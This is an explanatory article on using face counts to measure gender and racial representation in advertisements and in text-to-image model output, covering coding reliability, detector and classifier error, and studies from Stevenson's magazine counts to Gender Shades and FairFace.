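# Counting faces in advertisements and in AI-generated images: can the method audit demographic skew?

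## What is a face count, and how does it work?

A face count is a tally of the faces in a set of images, sorted by apparent gender, apparent race or both. Researchers who study advertising have used face counts since the 1950s, at first with magazines and a coding sheet, and more recently by running software on tens of thousands of pictures. In the past few years, they have applied the same software to text-to-image models, programs that produce a picture from a written description, to learn whom the models depict when the description mentions neither gender nor race.

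The categories in a face count are called "apparent" because whoever labels a face, person or machine, goes by looks alone, and the label may differ from the one the pictured person would choose. For this reason, Hong, Crichton and colleagues (2020), who counted 263 million faces in news footage for *Analyzing Who and What Appears in a Decade of US Cable TV*, wrote of "female-presenting" and "male-presenting" faces. They conceded that a two-way label fails to represent transgender and gender-nonconforming people. The apparent category is arguably the right one for a study of what audiences see, since audiences also have only looks to go by, but it is a poor basis for claims about who got the modelling work.

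### Counting by hand

Counting faces by hand is a form of content analysis, which Barari and Eisend (2024), in *Computational Content Analysis in Advertising Research*, describe as an objective and systematic technique for finding patterns in recorded communication and drawing inferences from them. The count is systematic mostly because the researcher decides, before looking at any images, which images belong to the set, what counts as one unit, which categories to use, and how a second coder will check the first.

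*Four Decades Of African American Portrayals In Magazine Advertising* (Stevenson, 2009) is a good example because its design is simple. It covered every advertisement showing people in four American magazines, including *Time* and *Sports Illustrated*, from four months of 1975, 1985, 1995 and 2005. Stevenson chose months that avoided the larger issues before holidays and the start of school. He left out drawings and cartoons, which gave him 1,542 advertisements. For each one he recorded how many people appeared, how many were Black, what occupation any Black person portrayed, and whether Black and white people appeared together as equals. An independent observer then recoded a random tenth of the advertisements and all of those with Black people in them. The two agreed on race in 91 percent of cases in the general check.

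Raw agreement, such as the 91 percent here, overstates coders' reliability when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ), where p₀ is the share of cases on which two labellers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Stevenson found Black people in 194 of the 1,542 advertisements, or 12.6 percent. Two observers who ticked "yes" at random at that rate would agree 78 percent of the time, mostly on "no". If the label was a simple yes or no, 91 percent agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.59.

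The choice of unit can distort results more than careless coding does. Stevenson counted advertisements, and found that the share with at least one Black person rose from 5.4 percent in 1975 to 21.1 percent in 2005. Black Americans made up 13.1 percent of the population in 2005, so he concluded that the magazines had passed the standard of fair representation. But he was comparing a share of advertisements with a share of people. Two people drawn at random from that population will include at least one Black person about 24 percent of the time. A magazine full of two-person advertisements could therefore reach 21 percent and still show too few Black people. A face count avoids this particular mistake because its unit is the face.

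Other hand counts were designed in much the same way. Stevenson's review of earlier work includes Kassarjian's study of advertisements from 1946 to 1965 and Cox's comparison of 1949–50 with 1967–68. Humphrey and Schuman (1984), in *The portrayal of blacks in magazine advertisements*, compared Black and white people in *Time* and *Ladies' Home Journal* for 1950 and 1980. The well-known early count of women is by Courtney and Lockeretz. They found, according to *Images of women in the advertising of six magazines*, that 9 percent of the women in 1970 advertisements appeared as workers, when 43.3 percent of American women were in the labour force.

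This tradition had two persistent problems, heavy labour and uneven rigour. Barari and Eisend cite a project that needed twelve students, with training and monitoring, to code 2,317 television commercials. *Content-Analysis Research* compared 128 published studies with Kassarjian's guidelines for the field and found that methods generally needed improvement, including in reliability.

### Counting by machine

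Software replaces the human coder, but the logic of the count stays the same. An and Kwak (2019), in *Gender and Racial Diversity in Commercial Brands' Advertising Images on Social Media*, ran 85,957 images through the full sequence of collecting, detecting, labeling, filtering, tallying and comparing. Each stage rests on an assumption that is not visible in the final percentages.

Researchers collecting the images have to decide what they are a sample of. An and Kwak treated everything a brand posted on its main Instagram or Facebook account as advertising. This definition is reasonable, though a billboard campaign might look quite different.

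A face detector then locates the faces, usually by drawing a box around each, without labelling them. This works as long as the faces resemble those the detector was trained on. In *Measuring Gender Representation in Animated Films*, Bamman, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on animated characters and scored them by average precision, which rewards finding faces and penalises false alarms. The detector they chose scored 41 out of 100 after training on photographs of people, and 83 after training on cartoon faces. Advertisements with illustrated families raise the same difficulty.

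Next, an attribute classifier assigns each detected face to a category. The categories usually come with the tool. Face++, the commercial service that An and Kwak used, sorted faces into White, Asian and Black. FairFace, a public collection of labelled photographs for training classifiers, has seven groups: White, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (2023) applied a FairFace classifier to generated images. Because Face++ has no Latino category, it must label a Latina woman White, Asian or Black. Two counts of the same pictures can therefore disagree even when both tools apply their own categories correctly.

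Many classifiers attach a confidence score to each label, and researchers commonly discard labels with low scores. An and Kwak used a threshold of 0.7. *BiasIG* (2026), an audit of image generators, reruns the labelling model when it returns "unknown" and discards the image if repeated attempts fail. Filtering makes the remaining labels more reliable, and it doesn't distort each group's share of the count if the uncertain faces are representative of all the faces. If the tool is more often unsure about one group, however, filtering lowers that group's share. Faces discarded this way and faces the detector never found are both missed faces, because neither are counted.

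Once the faces are labelled, the researcher calculates each group's share of the total and compares these shares with a reference distribution. Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, find two kinds of reference in common use, equal shares for every group and real-world figures such as census or employment statistics. The skew is the difference between the counted shares and the reference. One way to express the skew as a single number is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences and runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

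Barari and Eisend expect automation to reduce coding error because researchers can measure and tune a classifier's performance. Automation may reduce the number of errors, but a classifier applies the same rule to every image, so its errors tend to be in the same direction, and a larger sample does not correct them.

### A thousand invented advertisements

Suppose a researcher collects 1,000 advertisements, and careful human coders would find a total of 1,200 faces in 640 of them. The figures in this example are made up, and it assumes that the face detector never mistakes an object for a face.

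| | White | Black | Asian | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces in the images | 900 | 180 | 120 | 1,200 |
| Faces the detector finds | 828 | 153 | 108 | 1,089 |
| Faces left after the confidence filter | 800 | 135 | 100 | 1,035 |
| Faces with the correct label | 776 | 108 | 90 | 974 |
| Final tally, by label | 805 | 117 | 113 | 1,035 |

The detector misses 111 faces and the filter removes 54 more, so the count leaves out about one face in seven. It leaves out a quarter of the Black faces but only a ninth of the White ones.

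The classifier then mislabels 61 of the remaining 1,035 faces. To see which categories it confuses, the researcher has people label the same faces and compares the two sets of labels in a confusion matrix, which shows the share of faces from each true category that the classifier puts in each category. The "true" category is the one that careful human coders would choose.

| True category | Labelled White | Labelled Black | Labelled Asian |
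|---|---|---|---|
| White | 97.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Black | 14.8% | 80.0% | 5.2% |
| Asian | 9.0% | 1.0% | 90.0% |

The diagonal shows each group's recall, the share of its faces that the classifier labels correctly. Recall is 97 percent for White faces and 80 percent for Black faces. The 80 percent covers only faces that reached the classifier and passed the filter. Of the 180 Black faces in the advertisements, 108 (60 percent) end up in the tally under the right label. The classifier's overall accuracy is still 94 percent, close to the 95 to 96 percent for race that *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) reports for two classifiers on generated faces.

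The final tally is 77.8 percent White, 11.3 percent Black and 10.9 percent Asian, while the true shares are 75, 15 and 10 percent. The Asian share is nearly correct by luck, since 30 Asian faces dropped out of the count or were assigned to other groups, and 23 faces from other groups were counted as Asian.

An and Kwak rescaled the 2010 US census to the three groups that Face++ could label, which gives 80 percent White, 14.4 percent Black and 5.6 percent Asian. The correct share of Black people in the invented advertisements is slightly above the census share, but the counted share is clearly below it, so the researcher would report an under-representation that does not exist. The total variation distance from the census would not reveal this error, because it hardly changes, from 0.050 with the correct shares to 0.054 with the counted ones.

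### From an archive to a generator

To count faces in a text-to-image model's output, a researcher must first generate the pictures, because the model has no stock of finished ones. In the usual design, described by Smith and colleagues, a text encoder turns the written prompt into numbers. A large network, trained to approximate the distribution of its training images, then generates a compressed image guided by those numbers, and a decoder expands it into a full picture. The process is partly random, so the same prompt yields a different picture each time, and the researcher has to run it repeatedly to learn what the model tends to produce.

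Most audits of this kind use a neutral prompt, one that asks for a person without stating gender, race or age. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) ran four such prompts ("a human being", "a person", "an individual" and "someone", each followed by "photorealistic") 400 times each on two commercial generators. *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (2024) defines a model as biased if neutral prompts do not produce women and men with equal probability. Checking this requires labelling the people in the images and counting the labels. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) found that most studies classify the people in the images.

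Neutral prompts are hard to write. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026), a test of stereotyped defaults, had four language models judge its neutral prompts one at a time, and the models labelled only 74 to 89 percent neutral. Balestri's prompts contain nothing a reader would object to, yet on GPT Image 1.5, one of the generators, "a human being" produced 99.2 percent men and "someone" produced 27.5 percent.

*The Face of Persuasion* (2025) applies the method to both real and AI-generated advertisements. Its researchers used DeepFace, an attribute classifier, to label the people in a collection of real advertisements. They then had three image generators make new advertisements from the messages of the old ones, and repeated the analysis. The software runs equally well on both sets, but the real advertisements existed before the count and a second team can recount them, whereas the generated set depends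 on which prompts a researcher chose and how many images they made. Can a method built for an archive of advertisements also audit a generator, in the sense of supporting a claim about the model itself and not just about one batch of its images?

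## What have face counts found in advertising?

Automated counts of real advertisements have produced largely similar results for race. Four of them, each using different software, put the White share between 68 and 74 percent. The results for gender conflict, with women making up 61 percent of the faces in one count and men making up 64 percent of the people in another. The software may partly explain the difference, but the counts also draw on very different images and don't all use the face as their unit.

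### Brands on Instagram and Facebook

An and Kwak ran Face++ on images from 73 top international brands. They filtered out uncertain labels and excluded any brand with 50 or fewer images containing a face, a sensible precaution since a single photo shoot could otherwise determine a brand's score. The remaining faces on Instagram were 74.2 percent White, 16.8 percent Asian and 8.9 percent Black. The rescaled US census shares are 80 percent White, 5.6 percent Asian and 14.4 percent Black, so Asian people appeared at three times their census share, Black people at about three-fifths of theirs, and White people at slightly below theirs. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.11.

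Labelling error could explain some of the excess of faces labelled Asian. Some could also reflect the brands' customers outside the United States, whom the US census does not count.

An and Kwak also gave each brand two diversity ratios, one for gender and one for race. The racial ratio, on which a higher value means more diversity, averaged 0.219 on Instagram and 0.281 on Facebook. This makes Facebook the more diverse platform, but the shares by race favour Instagram. Differences in how much brands post may not explain the conflict. They could if the shares were pooled across brands, because brands that post more would dominate the total, while an average over brands gives each the same weight. But the White shares in the August 2019 preprint equal the sums of the brand averages in one of its charts, which suggests that they were not pooled. Another possibility is that the platform names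 were swapped somewhere, in which case the "Instagram" shares above might be Facebook's. Either way, the preprint doesn't establish which platform is more diverse.

A year earlier, An and Weber (2018), in *Diversity in Online Advertising*, studied 69 US brands on the same two platforms. They used face detection to infer the gender, race and age of the people in the posts and of the users who engaged with those posts. They wanted to know whether brands that lacked diversity were only mirroring their audiences, and whether users engage more with posts that show people like themselves.

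Comparing posts with users rather than with a census cancels part of the error if the software mislabels both sets of faces in the same way. It probably won't cancel all of it, because professional photographs and users' own pictures differ in lighting and pose. The comparison can also be circular. If people do engage more when they see their own group, a brand that pictures mostly White people will attract mostly White engagement, and its posts will seem to match its audience. The two studies are also not fully independent, since they share an author, a classifier and both platforms.

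Total face counts and average ratios don't show who appears with whom. Suppose 60 percent of the faces in two-person images belong to women. If people were paired at random, 48 percent of the pairs would be a woman and a man (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and a researcher needs this baseline before calling mixed pairs common or rare. An and Kwak obtained their baseline by shuffling, which breaks any link between the two people in a picture while preserving the overall numbers of women and men. In a later study of groups, *Effects of multiple models and group diversity in social media advertising*, Oc, Eisend and colleagues (2026) examine the age, ethnicity and gender of the models in leading brands' YouTube and Instagram advertisements.

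### One corpus, counted twice

In 2017, Hussain and colleagues published a corpus of more than 64,000 advertisement images. They searched Google for words associated with advertisements, such as "fast food", "cosmetics" and "electronics", then used a machine learning model to pick out the real advertisements from the results. Who appears in the corpus therefore depends on the words they chose and what Google returned for them, and a longer list of cosmetics terms would have brought in more women.

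Two teams have used different tools to count the people in the same set of advertisements, which allows a rare comparison. AlDahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Inclusive content reduces racial and gender biases*, kept the 14,184 images that show a person and labelled them with a classifier trained on FairFace. White people accounted for 73.9 percent of the advertisements, and White women alone for 49.6 percent. Aghazadeh and Kovashka, in *The Face of Persuasion*, used DeepFace and found that 73 percent of the people looked White, 13 percent Black, 8 percent Asian, 3 percent Latino and 2 percent Middle Eastern.

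The two White figures are almost identical, but they may match by coincidence, because AlDahoul and colleagues counted advertisements and Aghazadeh and Kovashka counted people. If most of the images show one person, the two units give similar results, and the match is weak evidence that both tools recognise White faces about equally often.

Two of the findings on gender are hard to reconcile. DeepFace labelled 64 percent of the people as men, but the New York University Abu Dhabi team found White women in about half of all the advertisements. Both could be true if the men tended to appear in groups. If each of those advertisements showed one woman and the rest showed none, a 64 percent male share would require about 88 men per 100 advertisements. But AlDahoul and colleagues also had GPT-4 Vision, a general-purpose model that answers questions about images, record which part of the body was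 visible for each gender. It made 3,321 entries for women and 3,138 for men, which is close to an even split. A tendency in DeepFace to label women as men would produce a gap like this one.

The topic figures in *The Face of Persuasion* suggest that some of its samples may have been small. The male share is 34.62 percent in beauty advertisements, 41.51 percent in clothing, and 76.92 percent in media and arts, which match 9 out of 26, 22 out of 53, and 10 out of 13. People in shopping advertisements are 92 percent White, 8 percent Asian and half men, which matches a sample of twelve with eleven White people, one Asian person and six men. Larger samples could produce the same percentages, but it would be odd for so many of them to reduce to such small fractions. If the samples were this small, the absence of Black people from shopping advertisements means very little, because a dozen people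 drawn at random from a population that is 13 percent Black will include no Black people about 19 percent of the time.

The share of men differs enough between topics to affect the overall gender figure. Men were a minority in beauty and clothing advertisements, but roughly three-quarters of the people in those about smoking and domestic violence. The corpus mixes product advertising with public service announcements, so changing the mix could change the overall share of men. The corpus is also heavily Western. Aghazadeh and Kovashka used a model to predict the target country of 13,172 images from language and addresses, and it assigned 10,335, or 78 percent, to the United States, Britain, Canada or Australia.

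The mixture of topics also makes results on facial expressions harder to interpret. AlDahoul and colleagues ran an expression classifier on the corpus. It labelled Middle Eastern people as angry, fearful or disgusted in 26 percent of the advertisements in which they appeared, Indian people in 21 percent and Black people in 16 percent, compared with 12 percent for White people and 7 percent for Asian people. One explanation is that advertisers portray some minorities more negatively. Another is that these groups appear more often in campaigns about human rights or violence, where few people of any race smile. In *The Face of Persuasion*, Black people made up 9 percent of those in human rights advertisements and 6 percent of those in clothing advertisements, which fits the second explanation, but the samples were too small to settle the matter. The classifier could also be labelling the same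 expression differently depending on race, a bias that AlDahoul and colleagues acknowledge in tools of this type. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare expressions within a single topic and have people check the labels.

They also report that women in the advertisements were more likely than men to appear full-length, as they are on film posters. The counts in their supplement do not support this. Of the 3,321 entries for women, 1,813 (55 percent) are full-body, compared with 1,776 of the 3,138 for men (57 percent). There are more full-length women only because there are more women overall. The same mistake is easy to make in any face count where one group is larger than another.

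Their findings on poses are more lopsided and less likely to depend on the choice of denominator. Of the advertisements that GPT-4 Vision described as showing someone in a sensual pose, 95.5 percent showed women in that pose, and of those with someone in a dominant pose, 88.8 percent showed men. Three human coders checked the model's descriptions and found them at least 81 percent accurate.

### Half a century of *Vogue*

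AlDahoul and colleagues applied the same race classifier to the 648 issues in the *Vogue USA* archive from 1970 to 2023. They counted 41,222 people on the inside pages, about 84 percent of them White. These pages include editorial photographs as well as advertisements, but the archive names the fashion house featured on each page, so the team could also count by advertiser. The White share was 83.7 percent for Chanel, 87.9 percent for Gucci, 86.7 percent for Ralph Lauren and 82.1 percent for Valentino.

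These shares are higher than in any of the online counts, and the long period is one likely reason. A brand's percentage combines advertisements from the 1970s with recent ones, so it depends on when the brand advertised as well as on whom it hired. Brands that appear twice under different names provide some evidence for this. "Christian Dior" is 86.7 percent White and "Dior" 56.8 percent, while "Saks & Company" is 85.5 percent White and "Saks Fifth Avenue" 34.8 percent. Presumably the archive changed how it recorded these names, and the less White entries come from later issues, since the magazine's covers also became more diverse after 2016. If so, a researcher who ranked brands from this data would mostly be ranking them by date. Some entries are also very small, and the percentages in one of the two for Tiffany are consistent with a total of only 14 people.

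The *Vogue* data include picture size, which most face counts ignore. The average White person took up 0.26 megapixels of the scanned page, compared with 0.19 for Middle Eastern and Indian people and 0.18 for Asian people. A face count treats a full-page portrait the same as a face at the back of a crowd, so in this magazine it understates how much of the page White people occupied relative to these three groups.

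### Web advertisements before and after May 2020

The largest count that clearly tracks faces over time is in *Diversity in Advertising in Times of Racial Unrest* (Hartmann, Netzer and Zalta, 2023). It covers display advertisements, each with an image and a headline, that ran in the United States from January 2019 to July 2021. According to Columbia Business School, where Netzer teaches, the data came from Taboola, which places sponsored links on other companies' websites. Clarifai, a commercial image analysis tool, labelled the people. Of 167,445 faces, 68.1 percent were White, 7.2 percent Black and 24.7 percent of some other race, and 60.8 percent were women. Black people made up 12.4 percent of the US population in the 2020 census.

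The 167,445 faces come from only 38,658 distinct images, each of which appears about four times on average. Hartmann and colleagues treated every advertisement in every month as a separate observation, so they counted an image that ran for six months six times, and again for each new headline. This gives more weight to pictures that advertisers kept using, which is arguably better than counting a one-week test and a year-long campaign equally, but it also makes the effective sample smaller than 167,445.

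They also kept only images with one or two faces of a certain size. Large faces are easier to classify, but this restriction excludes group scenes. If advertisers tend to add Black models to groups and use White models for solo portraits, the count will underrepresent Black people.

The same restriction rules out a comparison with Stevenson's magazines. Only 7.5 percent of the display advertisements include at least one Black person, about a third of his figure for 2005. But 93 percent of the display advertisements show a single face, and an advertisement with one face is less likely to include a Black person than one with several.

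The most informative result is that Black models appeared more often after a police officer murdered George Floyd in Minneapolis in May 2020. They appeared in 6.7 percent of the advertisements before the murder and 9.7 percent in the following six months. Different companies might have been advertising in the two periods, so Hartmann and colleagues fitted a regression that compares each advertiser with itself and allows for a steady trend. The odds of an advertisement featuring a Black model were 25 percent higher in the first month after the murder than the trend predicted, and 37 percent higher over the first two months. In monthly estimates, the effect lasted about four months, and there was a smaller rise in April 2021, when a jury convicted the officer. Models of other non-White races did not appear significantly more often.

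Hartmann and colleagues checked Clarifai against 130 images that people had labelled and found it 85 percent accurate for race. The 15 percent error rate is twice the Black share they were trying to measure, so the figure of 7.2 percent is unlikely to be accurate to the decimal point. Classifier error is much less likely to explain the increase, because Clarifai would have had to start labelling more non-Black people as Black in June 2020 and stop a few months later. In general, a trend measured with the same tool on the same source is more reliable than the level at any one point.

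Quartz's *An analysis of 27,000 Instagram images show that fashion's BLM reckoning was mostly bluster*, from 2021, covered the same period but measured skin tone. It found that light skin still clearly dominated among people on the feeds of fashion and beauty brands. Measuring skin tone avoids assigning people to races, but lighting and editing affect it more directly, so Quartz left out black-and-white images and any with filters that had obviously altered someone's complexion. The finding is compatible with a temporary rise, because a 45 percent increase in a share of 6.7 percent is large in relative terms, but someone scrolling through the results would still see mostly White people.

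### Counts by the companies that sell advertising

Some counts come from the advertising business. Marianna Nash, an editor at Google's marketing publication Think with Google, draws on an analysis of race in advertising from August 2020 by the Geena Davis Institute, a non-profit organisation that studies who appears in the media. It covered 30 countries, from Argentina to Vietnam, a much wider range than the academic counts cover. However, racial categories that make sense in the United States may not describe how people in Egypt or Malaysia see one another. If a single set of labels were applied to all 30 countries, the results would look more comparable than they are.

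Facebook's study *Diverse and inclusive representation in online advertising* combines a consumer survey, an analysis of Facebook advertisements, and brand lift studies, which compare people who saw a campaign with similar people who did not. Most earlier research had covered television, print and radio rather than online advertising.

Google and Facebook earn most of their money from advertisers and use this research to advise them on making better advertisements. A finding that diverse casts improve results suits everyone involved, including the people whose representation would improve. This doesn't mean the counts are wrong, but it is a reason to want the sampling rules and coding instructions before relying on the counts. The companies also have records of which advertisements people saw, which academic researchers usually lack.

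### Posted, paid for and shown

An and Kwak's method counts each image once, however many people saw it, but exposure is extremely uneven. In the data that Hartmann and colleagues used, the median advertisement received 125,715 impressions (appearances on someone's screen), while the mean for an advertisement in a single month was 1.7 million. A small number of images therefore accounted for most of what people saw, and the racial makeup of the people in those images could differ a lot from that of the whole set.

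In an invented example, a brand posts 100 advertisements with one person in each, and 20 of the people are Black. The brand spends $10,000 on promotion, including $1,500 on those 20 ads. They cost $5 per thousand impressions and the others cost $10, because the platform's software predicts that more people will click on the cheaper ads.

| | Black model | Other model | Share with a Black model |
|---|---|---|---|
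| Advertisements posted | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| Money spent | $1,500 | $8,500 | 15% |
| Impressions, all users | 300,000 | 850,000 | 26% |
| Impressions, Black users | 150,000 | 100,000 | 60% |
| Impressions, other users | 150,000 | 750,000 | 17% |

Compared with a census share of 14.4 percent, Black models are overrepresented in the brand's posts, about proportionally represented by spending, and heavily overrepresented by impressions. None of these figures involves a labelling error. The share of posts is the right measure for judging what the brand chose to produce, and the share of spending for judging which pictures it chose to promote. Judging the effect on audiences requires impressions, preferably broken down by viewer. In this example, non-Black users see a Black model in one advertisement out of six, and Black users see one in more than half.

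Splits like the one in the last two rows can come from the advertiser's targeting or from the platform's delivery. *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), a study of Facebook, describes how advertisers can choose an audience by demographic attributes, behaviour or lists of specific people, and notes the concern that such choices exclude some groups. The platform then decides which eligible users see the advertisement. The study found that this second step skewed delivery by gender and race even when the advertiser had targeted neutrally, and that the advertisement's budget and content both affected the skew. Since the people in the picture are part of the content, casting can influence who sees an advertisement.

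Click rates give some idea of how strong this effect might be. In the data from Hartmann and colleagues, people clicked on 0.159 percent of impressions for advertisements with Black models and 0.116 percent for the rest, a difference of more than a third. A platform that rewards clicks would presumably show advertisements with Black models more often. However, most of the difference seems to come from which companies use Black models and when they advertise. After controlling for the advertiser, the month and features of the advertisement, the odds of a click were only about 8 percent higher with a Black model than with an all-White cast. Over billions of auctions, even that modest advantage could produce a noticeable gap between the share posted and the share shown.

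Hartmann and colleagues could not see who was clicking. Black users might have responded to Black models, or the platform might have been sending advertisements with Black models to people likely to respond. To investigate, they ran an experiment in which 150 Black, 150 White and 150 Asian participants saw advertisements that were identical except for the model's race. Participants said they were more likely to click when the model was Black, and White participants accounted for most of the effect. The experiment took place after the protests of 2020, when people may have been unusually keen to give that answer. It also measured only preference, so it can't show how the platform delivered the advertisements. To fill in the last two rows of the table for a real campaign, a researcher would need the platform's delivery records and a way to determine the race of the users in them.

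## How often do the tools miss or mislabel faces in photographs?

The software used to count faces in advertisements can miss a face or mislabel it. Accuracy figures usually cover only the labels, so a tool can score well and still miss many faces.

### Gender labels

The best-known test of gender labels is Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018). It used the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These parliaments had a high share of women, and most people in the six countries have either quite dark or quite light skin. A dermatologist gave each face one of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to judge the risk of skin cancer. The study called types I to III lighter and types IV to VI darker. In April and May 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through gender classifiers sold by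 Microsoft, Face++ and IBM, which mislabeled the following shares of each group.

| | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Microsoft's classifier mislabelled the gender of about one face in sixteen overall, but about one in five among darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru define the error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean the share of wrong labels among all faces labelled female. However, their numbers fit the group sizes only if the rate is one minus recall, the share of women labelled male. Face++ therefore labelled 34.5 percent of darker-skinned women as male, or about 93 of 271. It labelled only about two of the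 318 darker-skinned men as female, so the errors barely offset each other.

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality explained the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper and more uniform in pose. They analyzed the South African parliament separately because its portraits were consistent and included both skin groups. The classifiers' error rates there were 24 to 36 percent for darker-skinned women and at most 1.6 percent for lighter-skinned men.

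Skin colour itself may not cause the errors. Buolamwini and Gebru suggested that it might go along with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) reports that skin type by itself had very little effect in its experiments. Short hair could also have explained the errors, since most of the misclassified dark-skinned women had it. But *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) reports that hair length was not the cause either, based on tests with faces cropped to exclude the hair. Its evidence pointed to differences in the structure of the lips, eyes and cheeks.

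IBM's confidence scores were close to 1 for lighter-skinned people but ranged from about 0.75 to 1 for darker-skinned women. A filter at 0.7, the threshold An and Kwak used with Face++, would have kept nearly all of these women, including those with wrong labels. A filter at 0.9 would have removed some of the wrong labels, but it would also have excluded many darker-skinned women from the count.

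*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit did not cover, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 percent for the same group. The improvement is impressive, but the three companies already knew how the test worked, and it used official portraits, which are easy to classify.

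A year later, *FairFace* (Kärkkäinen and Joo, 2021) tested four commercial services on harder material. The test used 7,476 adult faces from the paper's own collection, mostly ordinary Flickr photographs, with equal numbers of women and men from each of seven racial groups. The table covers two of those groups. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of faces the service missed, and the second is the percentage of detected faces it assigned the wrong gender.

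| | White women | White men | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 0.0 / 7.7 | 0.0 / 3.4 | 0.0 / 9.9 | 0.0 / 4.5 |
| Microsoft | 15.5 / 2.7 | 22.1 / 0.2 | 20.4 / 3.8 | 25.8 / 3.3 |
| Face++ | 0.6 / 10.7 | 0.9 / 3.2 | 0.6 / 19.0 | 1.3 / 4.4 |
| IBM | 0.4 / 8.6 | 1.5 / 1.9 | 0.4 / 23.9 | 3.0 / 4.4 |

Among the faces it detected, Face++ still labelled 19 percent of Black women and 23 percent of Indian women as men. Amazon and Microsoft labelled Indian faces more accurately than White ones, so skin colour does not predict the errors very well here either. Microsoft had the most accurate labels of the four services but by far the worst detection, and it missed a quarter of the Black men. A researcher who compared only the labels would choose Microsoft without noticing the missed faces. Perhaps Microsoft's detector skipped the faces that its classifier would have mislabelled.

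These commercial results date from August 2019, so they are a reasonable guide to the tools behind the older advertising counts but a poor one to what the same companies sell now, since a vendor can replace a model within months. The figures for open software are newer. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) found that the FairFace classifier labelled gender correctly for 97 percent of the people in the Chicago Face Database, a set of portraits made for psychology research. In *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026) tested three open classifiers, including DeepFace and FairFace, on generated faces and found that they misclassified women more often than men. This fits the suspicion that DeepFace counted some of the women in the Hussain corpus of advertisements as men.

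### Missed faces

Microsoft's detector missed more men than women in all seven racial groups, about 20 percent of men and 14 percent of women on average. Other detectors also tend to do worse on men. In *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection*, Dooley, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested three commercial and three academic detectors on five million images, made by damaging 66,662 photographs in 75 ways each with simulated noise, blur, bad weather and digital distortion. In 19 of the 24 combinations of detector and photo collection, the damage impaired detection of masculine-presenting people more. The researchers suspect this is because hair makes women's heads take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test this.

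Age and skin tone gave more consistent results. The detectors always made the most errors on the oldest people, and all six were less reliable for darker-skinned people. An earlier version of the work, *Robustness Disparities in Commercial Face Detection* (2021), reports an error rate of 9.7 percent for darker skin and 8.5 percent for lighter skin. Among younger men, the detectors made 27 errors with darker skin for every 20 with lighter skin. Dim lighting made five of the six detectors less reliable, and the gap between skin tones disappeared in dimly lit pictures, perhaps because every face was hard to find.

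Dooley and colleagues had no independent record of where the faces were, so they compared each detector's output on the damaged picture with its output on the original. A face that the detector missed in both did not count as an error. Their figures therefore measure how easily poor image quality disrupts a detector, but not the share of faces it misses in clean photographs.

Moussi, Ronval and colleagues (2026), in *WIDER-FAIR*, measured misses directly. They added labels for apparent ethnicity and sex to 16,256 pictures from WIDER FACE, a standard test collection that already marks where each face is, and trained a detector called YOLOv5 on part of the set. To test the effect of the training data, they also trained one version without Asian faces, one without Black faces and one without Indian faces. These three versions found 84 to 87 percent of Black faces and 89 to 92 percent of faces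 in the other groups. The lowest figure for Black faces came from the version trained without them, but leaving out Asian or Indian faces hardly affected detection of those groups.

The detector found 76 percent of women's faces and 73 percent of men's. According to Moussi and colleagues, earlier studies disagree about whether detectors miss women or men more often, but agree that detectors work less well on darker-skinned people. Detection rates in the gender tests were about 15 points lower than in the ethnicity tests, presumably because the pictures were different. If so, the choice of pictures affected detection more than the race or gender of the people in them.

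They also removed any picture with a badly blurred, mostly hidden or very small face. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of ethnicity, but it excludes many crowd scenes, where detectors probably miss the most people.

Poor-quality pictures caused far more misses in a test by Jung, An and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing the Accuracy of Four Popular Face Recognition Tools*. The team included An and Kwak, who later used Face++ for their study of brands. They tested four services on 52,478 photographs from IMDb and Wikipedia, where the person may be in profile or wearing a helmet. IBM found a face in 79.7 percent of the pictures, Amazon in 76.8, Microsoft in 71.2 and Face++ in 62.4. Face++ had the lowest rate in the article's table, although the text treats its figure as the best of the four.

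Face++ also found a face in all 467 Twitter profile pictures, while the other tools missed between 6 and 10 percent. That is odd for a tool that came last on another set. One possible explanation is that the team used Face++ to choose the Twitter pictures. The 2019 test has a similar weakness, because every FairFace picture shows a face that some detector had already found. The 99 percent detection rate for Face++ in that test therefore applies only to faces that software can find. Advertisements are probably of intermediate difficulty, because they have professional lighting but also plenty of sunglasses, profiles and people in the background.

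Jung and colleagues recommend using more than one tool. In their test, IBM found a face in at least 17 percent of the pictures where Face++ found none. But the benefit is limited because the tools tend to fail on the same pictures. All four services succeeded on 53 percent of the IMDb and Wikipedia pictures, compared with the 27 percent expected if they had missed faces independently.

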